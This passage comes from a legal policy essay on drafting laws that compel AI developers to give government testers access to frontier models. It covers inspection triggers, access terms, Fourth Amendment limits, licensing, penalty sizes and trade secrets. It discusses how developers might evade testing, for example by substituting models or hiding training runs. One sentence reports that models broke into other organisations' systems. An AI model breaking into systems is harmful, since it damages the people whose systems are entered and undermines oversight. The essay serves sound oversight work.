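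The ministry can open a "fact-finding investigation" if it suspects a breach of these duties or receives a complaint about one. It can order the company to submit material, and its officials can enter the company's offices to examine books, documents and other items. If they find a breach, the ministry can order the company to stop or correct it. Foreign companies above a certain size must appoint a representative in South Korea to whom the ministry can send its orders.

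South Korean officials may enter a developer's premises, whereas the EU's AI Office has no express power of entry for general-purpose models. But the Korean officials may enter only to examine what is already there. The Act does not clearly oblige a developer to run a model for them or give them an account on it, and an American developer's Korean office is unlikely to hold anything more sensitive than sales contracts.

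The penalty is also small. The maximum fine for disobeying an order to stop or correct a breach is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. A developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion earns that much in about half a minute. The European Commission learned from Hoechst in 1987 that a fixed fine of this size has little effect on a company determined to refuse entry to inspectors. South Korea's inspectors will have to rely on developers caring more about their reputation there, or about the orders themselves, than about the fine.

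## How to draft a power that compels access to a model

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) examined what the US government could do under existing law and concluded that a robust system for tracking and licensing the most powerful models would almost certainly need new legislation. Drafting that legislation involves a series of choices, and a careless one can leave a developer with a lawful way to refuse access.

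### What triggers a test

A law can order tests of every major model, let the regulator pick models by risk, or wait for an incident.

Routine testing is the easiest to defend in court, because no developer can say that the regulator singled it out. It is also feasible in such a small industry. If five developers each finished six major models a year, and each model took one team four weeks to test, the regulator would need 120 team-weeks a year, or about three teams. The danger is that developers will learn what the testers ask and prepare their models for it.

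Choosing models by risk, as the EU's AI Office does, lets a small staff concentrate on the most worrying ones, but companies can then dispute why they were chosen. A developer that had criticised the government could claim retaliation, as Media Matters did to stop the FTC.

An incident gives inspectors a clear reason to investigate, but the harm may already have happened. A developer that expects an inspection after every incident report also has a reason to decide that an event was not serious enough to report.

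Some writers want testers to stay permanently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines four "AI Assurance Levels", from a time-limited system audit to continuous verification that would hold up even against a company trying to deceive the auditors. A LessWrong post, *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, argues for continuous access, drawing mainly on how governments supervise banks. Continuous access would catch more, but a judge is also most likely to see it as a search that never ends. A first statute should probably attempt no more than a routine test of each new leading model and a power to return after an incident. Neither power should require the regulator to suspect a breach.

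### Who gives the order

Peter Wills, a legal scholar, makes the fullest case for giving this power to government officials. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* defines supervision as officials being able to see a company's private information outside any formal investigation and having discretion to act on it. Wills admits that supervisors can become too deferential to an industry that pays far better than the government, and that their access makes them a target for hackers. The longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, accepts such discretion only where no other kind of regulation can work, and argues that this is the case for frontier AI.

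Private verifiers would avoid the salary problem, but the July text of the FRONTIER Act gives them little reason to be strict beyond the risk of losing their licence. The developer chooses and pays its independent verification organization (IVO). The U.S. House of Representatives text also makes a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits if a model it assessed causes a catastrophe. The only exception is wilful misconduct that kills or seriously injures someone, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

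If the government does the testing, Congress has to pick a department. Most of the bills would give the job to Commerce, which also promotes American business. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give it to the Department of Energy and make the testing programme mandatory, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That department's laboratories have guarded nuclear weapons secrets for decades, which would help if testers ever had to handle model weights.

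No single official should be able to stop the power from being used. State attorneys general are the obvious backup, and California already has a stake because its law lets developers design their own safety practices and relies on public bodies to check their claims. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, supports this approach but urges the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. A drafter could also limit how long a federal lawsuit pauses a state's case, perhaps to 60 days.

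### Which models

A threshold based on computing power is easy to check but goes out of date quickly. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), would regulate large developers instead of particular models, as American law does with banks and insurers. An access power over a developer would reach all its models, including those used only by its own staff. It would miss a small firm with an unusually dangerous model, so a careful drafter would cover every model of a large developer and any model above a threshold, whoever trained it.

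The law should explicitly apply to unreleased models from the start of their main training run. The EU's AI Act does not, so lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Office can test them. In a September letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a coalition also called for more scrutiny of models before companies deploy them internally.

Developers change their models constantly, so if an order names one model, the company could reply that the model no longer exists in that form. An access power therefore needs the same wording as the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, which cover fine-tuned, compressed or merged versions of a model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

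A company could also hide a training run. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes random or routine audits of large data centres, but describes hidden runs as one of the less worrying kinds of evasion, because few data centres can handle such a run and their owners had to report them to the government at the time. That duty ended when President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order, so a new statute would have to restore it.

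### Access that works

The European Commission's implementing rules are a better template than the FRONTIER Act, whose wording on access is too vague to copy. The Commission's rules name the kinds of access and forbid constraints that impede the evaluation.

A ban on degrading access is easier to enforce if the law spells out what the developer has to do:

- run the model on its own computers, at a speed that the order sets, until the tests end;
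- give the testers the version that it plans to release or already uses, and warn them before changing it;
- switch off filters on request, and hand over any version without safeguards that its staff already use;
- leave the testers' queries unread;
- let the people who trained and tested the model answer questions.

Congress would have to decide whether a developer must also build a version of the model without safeguards if it doesn't already have one. Without that version, testers can't find out what the model would do for someone who had removed the safeguards. But requiring the developer to build it would turn the order into a demand for engineering work, which a judge is more likely to find unreasonable. Limiting the duty to a fixed number of staff days might help.

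It is harder to catch a developer giving testers a different model from the one it releases than to catch it slowing the model down. Anyone who holds a model's weights can compute a short code from them that changes if any weight changes. If a developer had to register this code before the tests and again at release, the regulator could tell whether the released model was the one tested. The code would not show a hidden filter, so testers also need a power, like the AI Office's, to sign up as ordinary customers after release.

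Demanding weights in every case would also be a mistake, because it would give developers their best argument in court. The statute could instead make queries the default, require a written reason before testers examine the weights at the developer's site, and forbid testers to take a copy away without a judge's permission.

### How soon

Kansas gives dog kennels 30 minutes after an inspector arrives to make their premises available (Tenth Circuit, 2024). An AI developer needs longer, but not much longer if the model is already running. Five days for query access and ten for examining weights would be a reasonable starting point, with more time for anything engineers have to build.

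The law must also require the developer to notify the regulator before release, perhaps 30 days before a launch or wide use by its own staff. Without notice, the regulator would learn about the model only when the developer's customers do. A judge may find the notice period unreasonable if it is too short.

Congress should put these numbers in the statute. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) supports a system of government approval for AI models but warns that administrative procedure may be too slow for the technology. OSHA lost two years to such procedure over warrants without notice.

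### Is querying a model a search?

No American court has decided whether government testers carry out a search when they query a private model, so any answer is an inference from older cases.

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* explains that the government conducts a search if it physically intrudes on a protected place to get information, or if it violates an expectation of privacy that society considers reasonable. Testers who log in from their own office do not physically intrude on anything. But a developer that keeps an unreleased model behind passwords and confidentiality agreements clearly expects privacy, and a judge would probably find that expectation reasonable, so compelled access to the model is probably a search. Questioning a public chatbot is not a search, since anyone can do it.

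A regulator would rather have a court treat the model's answers as records or reports, because the lenient test for subpoenas would then apply. It could cite a recent case in which Wheely, a ride company, unsuccessfully challenged New York City's rules requiring such companies to report the time, driver and location of their trips. According to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Defeats Privacy Challenge to Ride-Share Trip-Reporting Rules* (2026), Judge Colleen McMahon ruled on 10 April 2026 that the rules did not impose an administrative search in violation of the Fourth Amendment or compel speech in violation of the First. A regulator could argue by analogy that a duty to report how a model answers a set of questions is also constitutional, whether or not a court calls it a search.

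The ruling is on appeal and may be overturned. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argues in *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Wheely USA Inc. v. New York Second Circuit* that the judge misunderstood precompliance review and took too broad a view of which industries are closely regulated. A developer could also cite the Los Angeles hotel case. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, the appeals court in that case treated an inspection of guest registers as a search because the registers were the hotels' private property. Unlike trip data, which exist whether or not the city asks for them, a model's answers exist only after someone has run it.

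That last difference is a reason to consider model access new. The developer has to supply computers, electricity and staff so that the government can produce information nobody had before. This falls between ordering a company to write a report and ordering it to hand over its product, an area the salt producers' case left open.

Whether a court treats querying a model as a search or as compliance with a subpoena matters less to a drafter than it seems to. A company can challenge a subpoena before it risks punishment. If querying is a search, the Second Circuit's *Hudson Shore Associates Ltd. P'ship v. New York* (2025) permits warrantless administrative searches if their main purpose is something other than general crime control and the owner has a similar chance of precompliance review. A statute that offers this review and keeps prosecutors out of the testing team is therefore fairly safe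 legally either way.

### Could a statute skip the review?

The alternative is to treat AI developers as a closely regulated industry. If the law met the three conditions from the Burger junkyard case, the regulator could then punish a refusal at once. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center, in deciding whether an industry is closely regulated, the court in the Kansas kennel case looked at the industry's history of warrantless inspections, how extensive its rules are, whether other jurisdictions regulate it similarly, and the threat it poses.

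The first two factors weigh against treating AI development as a closely regulated industry, because nobody has ever inspected AI developers without a warrant and American rules for them are thin. The third is unclear, because the EU and South Korea have such powers but a court may count only other US states. The strongest argument for close regulation is the threat the industry poses, since models from two leading companies broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. A new industry could also qualify without a long history, and the Supreme Court has used nuclear power as an example.

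Many lawyers would dispute the comparison. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, argues in *Warrantless inspections of businesses* that lower courts have ignored the Supreme Court's insistence that the exception is narrow.

Warrantless inspections have to meet the three conditions even in a dangerous industry, and necessity would be the hard one for AI. Courts allowed them for gun shops and junkyards because owners who had warning could remove the evidence. Testing a model takes weeks and needs the developer's help, so it would be difficult to persuade a judge that ten days of review beforehand would ruin the test. Someone could delete training logs in minutes, but an immediate order to preserve them would solve that problem without a search.

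The risks are lopsided. If Congress relied on the exception and the Supreme Court disagreed, the penalties for refusal would fall, as they did in Los Angeles, and developers could turn testers away until Congress amended the law. Review costs about two weeks. It might work like this:

1. On day 0 the regulator serves a written order that names the model, the level of access and the reason.
2. By day 5 the developer gives access or files an objection in one named federal court. Until the court rules, it must preserve the model and its logs, and may not release the model.
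3. By day 15 the judge decides whether the statute authorises the order, whether the regulator followed its own plan, and whether the level of access is reasonable.
4. On day 17 access begins. A developer that still refuses faces contempt and daily penalties.

The ban on release during the dispute is the important part because every day in court would postpone the developer's own launch, whereas delay helps the company in an ordinary subpoena fight. The ban restricts the developer before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous, so it needs to be short and to end automatically if the judge misses the deadline. No court has considered such a rule.

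The FRONTIER Act's rules on emergency orders include some useful wording. A single court in Washington hears challenges and must set a schedule within ten days. Filing a challenge does not suspend the order, and a judge can issue an injunction without the usual proof of irreparable harm. But a developer generally cannot challenge a provisional order in court. It can ask for a hearing before an official chosen by the Secretary of Commerce, while risking a penalty of up to $10 million a day for disobeying the order. A drafter who copied this procedure into an access power would risk a court ruling that the official is not neutral.

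### Access as the price of a licence

Wills proposes that Congress forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a computing threshold, unless the developer submits to supervision. A developer that refused testers would then lose its permission to train. Kansas uses the same method for kennels, whose owners can lose their licences if they refuse an inspection.

Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept a licensing system. The main free-speech objection is that it is a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, and that even if it protected more, courts would tend to allow an approval process with proper procedural safeguards. They also advise regulators to define exactly when a developer becomes entitled to build or release a model, because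 due process protects entitlements. Their paper covers free speech, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment, but does not analyse inspections under the Fourth Amendment.

A licence helps less on that question than its supporters hope. The Kansas kennel owners have a live claim that the state made them give up Fourth Amendment rights to get a licence, and an AI developer would bring the same claim. A condition that required a company to admit anyone, at any time, for any purpose would be vulnerable. One that required only the tests set out in the statute, subject to the review it provides, would probably be upheld, but largely because of the review rather than the licence. The main advantage of a licence is that the government can penalise refusal without suing anyone.

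The July FRONTIER text comes close to requiring a licence, though it doesn't use the word. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a disclosure statement naming its owners, offices and contacts. Congress could require that statement to include consent to testing. It would also have to change the $10,000-a-day penalty for ignoring the rule.

### What 90 days of refusal would cost

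Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of €50 billion, or about €137 million a day, has finished a new model, and the regulator orders access to it. The developer suspects that the tests would reveal a problem that takes 90 days to fix. It refuses access for 90 days and, unless something stops it, sells the model during that time.

The gain depends on how much the model would add to turnover and how much of that is profit. If it would add 10%, and half of the extra income is profit, then:

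*€50 billion × 10% × 90/365 × 50% ≈ €616 million*

The regulator can see an open refusal, so if it is willing to impose the penalty, refusing is profitable only when the gain exceeds the penalty. The table uses an exchange rate of one dollar to one euro and the maximum penalty in each case.

| Consequence | Cost of 90 days | Refusing pays if the model adds more than | Who could order access, and how soon |
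|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Nothing | 0% of turnover | Nobody |
| $1 million a day (July FRONTIER text) | $90 million | About 1.5% | A federal judge after an attorney general sues, if the bill passes; weeks at best |
| 1% of turnover (EU competition law) | €500 million | About 8% | The European Commission, at once by decision, but only to inspect for competition breaches |
| 5% of average daily turnover (EU competition law) | €616 million | 10% | The same; the penalty runs from a date that the Commission sets |
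| 3% of turnover (EU AI Act) | €1.5 billion | About 24% | The European Commission, already, by a deadline in its decision; the fine comes months or years later |
| Block on release | All income from the model | Never, while the block lasts | Under a licensing law, automatic until the tests are done |

The fixed penalty of $1 million a day is too small for a company of this size, because almost any important new model would add more than 1.5% to its turnover. The 5% daily penalty happens to equal the gain in this example.

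The EU's 3% is a maximum. The Commission fined E.ON and IFF about 0.15% of turnover for obstruction, and at that rate this company would pay €75 million, less than under the American bill. No percentage in the table would deter a developer whose model added 30% to turnover, since 90 days would then be worth about €1.85 billion, not counting customers it might win from a slower rival.

A block removes the gain from a model, so it works however valuable the model is. It can also be fast. *License to model* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that in 2026 the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a demand, and that Anthropic disabled access to the most powerful version of its Fable model. The paper describes the administration's reviews as voluntary in name but backed by a threat of immediate restrictions.

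That speed is a good reason to write the power down. Officials who can shut off a product within 90 minutes could use that power against a company they dislike. The July FRONTIER text would make its own emergency procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A block imposed on a company for refusing access needs similar limits. It should end as soon as the testers get in and cover only new releases, because businesses may already depend on older models.

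It does little about a model that the company never meant to sell. For such a model, the judge's contempt power is the best tool, since a judge can keep raising the fine until the company complies. Congress could also let juries treat a refusal as evidence of negligence if the model later harms someone. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harm, with no blanket exemption, would create consequences for developers who breach their other duties.

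### Keeping the secrets

Developers will argue that testing endangers their trade secrets, and they have some constitutional basis for objecting. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law that makes developers publish general information about their training data, claiming that the state was taking its property without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any secret, and xAI appealed. In *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, Musser (2026) expects stronger claims against rules that require more detailed disclosure.

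Few precedents address compelled disclosure of trade secrets. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the EPA could not use a pesticide maker's data to approve rivals' products without compensation after promising to keep the data secret. A federal appeals court later struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients. That law would have destroyed the secrets by making them public. A power of access is probably much safer legally than a duty to publish if testers keep what they learn confidential, although no court has ruled on this for AI.

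Careful drafting can further improve a statute's odds in court. Musser suggests an arbitration procedure for companies that want compensation, because the Supreme Court accepted one for pesticide makers, while the tobacco law, which had none, was struck down entirely. Musser also advises against promising permanent secrecy, because such a promise bound the EPA. That advice needs adjusting for model testing, since developers will fight harder if they think their weights might become public. A drafter could promise secrecy for weights, code and raw transcripts, and reserve the right to publish the findings and the fact of any refusal.

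Transcripts belong on that list because a competitor with enough of them can train a cheaper copy of the model that behaves much like the original.

It also matters who receives the data. New York's rule that ride companies must report trips to the city survived its first court test in April 2026. Four months later, the Second Circuit (2026) rejected another New York law, which made food delivery apps share customers' details with restaurants, because it went further than necessary, according to Insurance Journal's *NYC Law on Sharing Food Delivery Apps' Data Unconstitutional, Appeals Court Rules* (2026). The cases raised different claims, but they suggest that a law should send model data to the regulator and its contractors, not to anyone who might compete with the developer.

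An access order should leave out customers' private conversations. A developer's logs hold millions of them, and testers rarely need them to find out what a model can do. Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* that forcing cloud companies to give the government access to their users' data may be an unconstitutional search. A regulator that needs some of the conversations after an incident should have to ask a judge for them separately.
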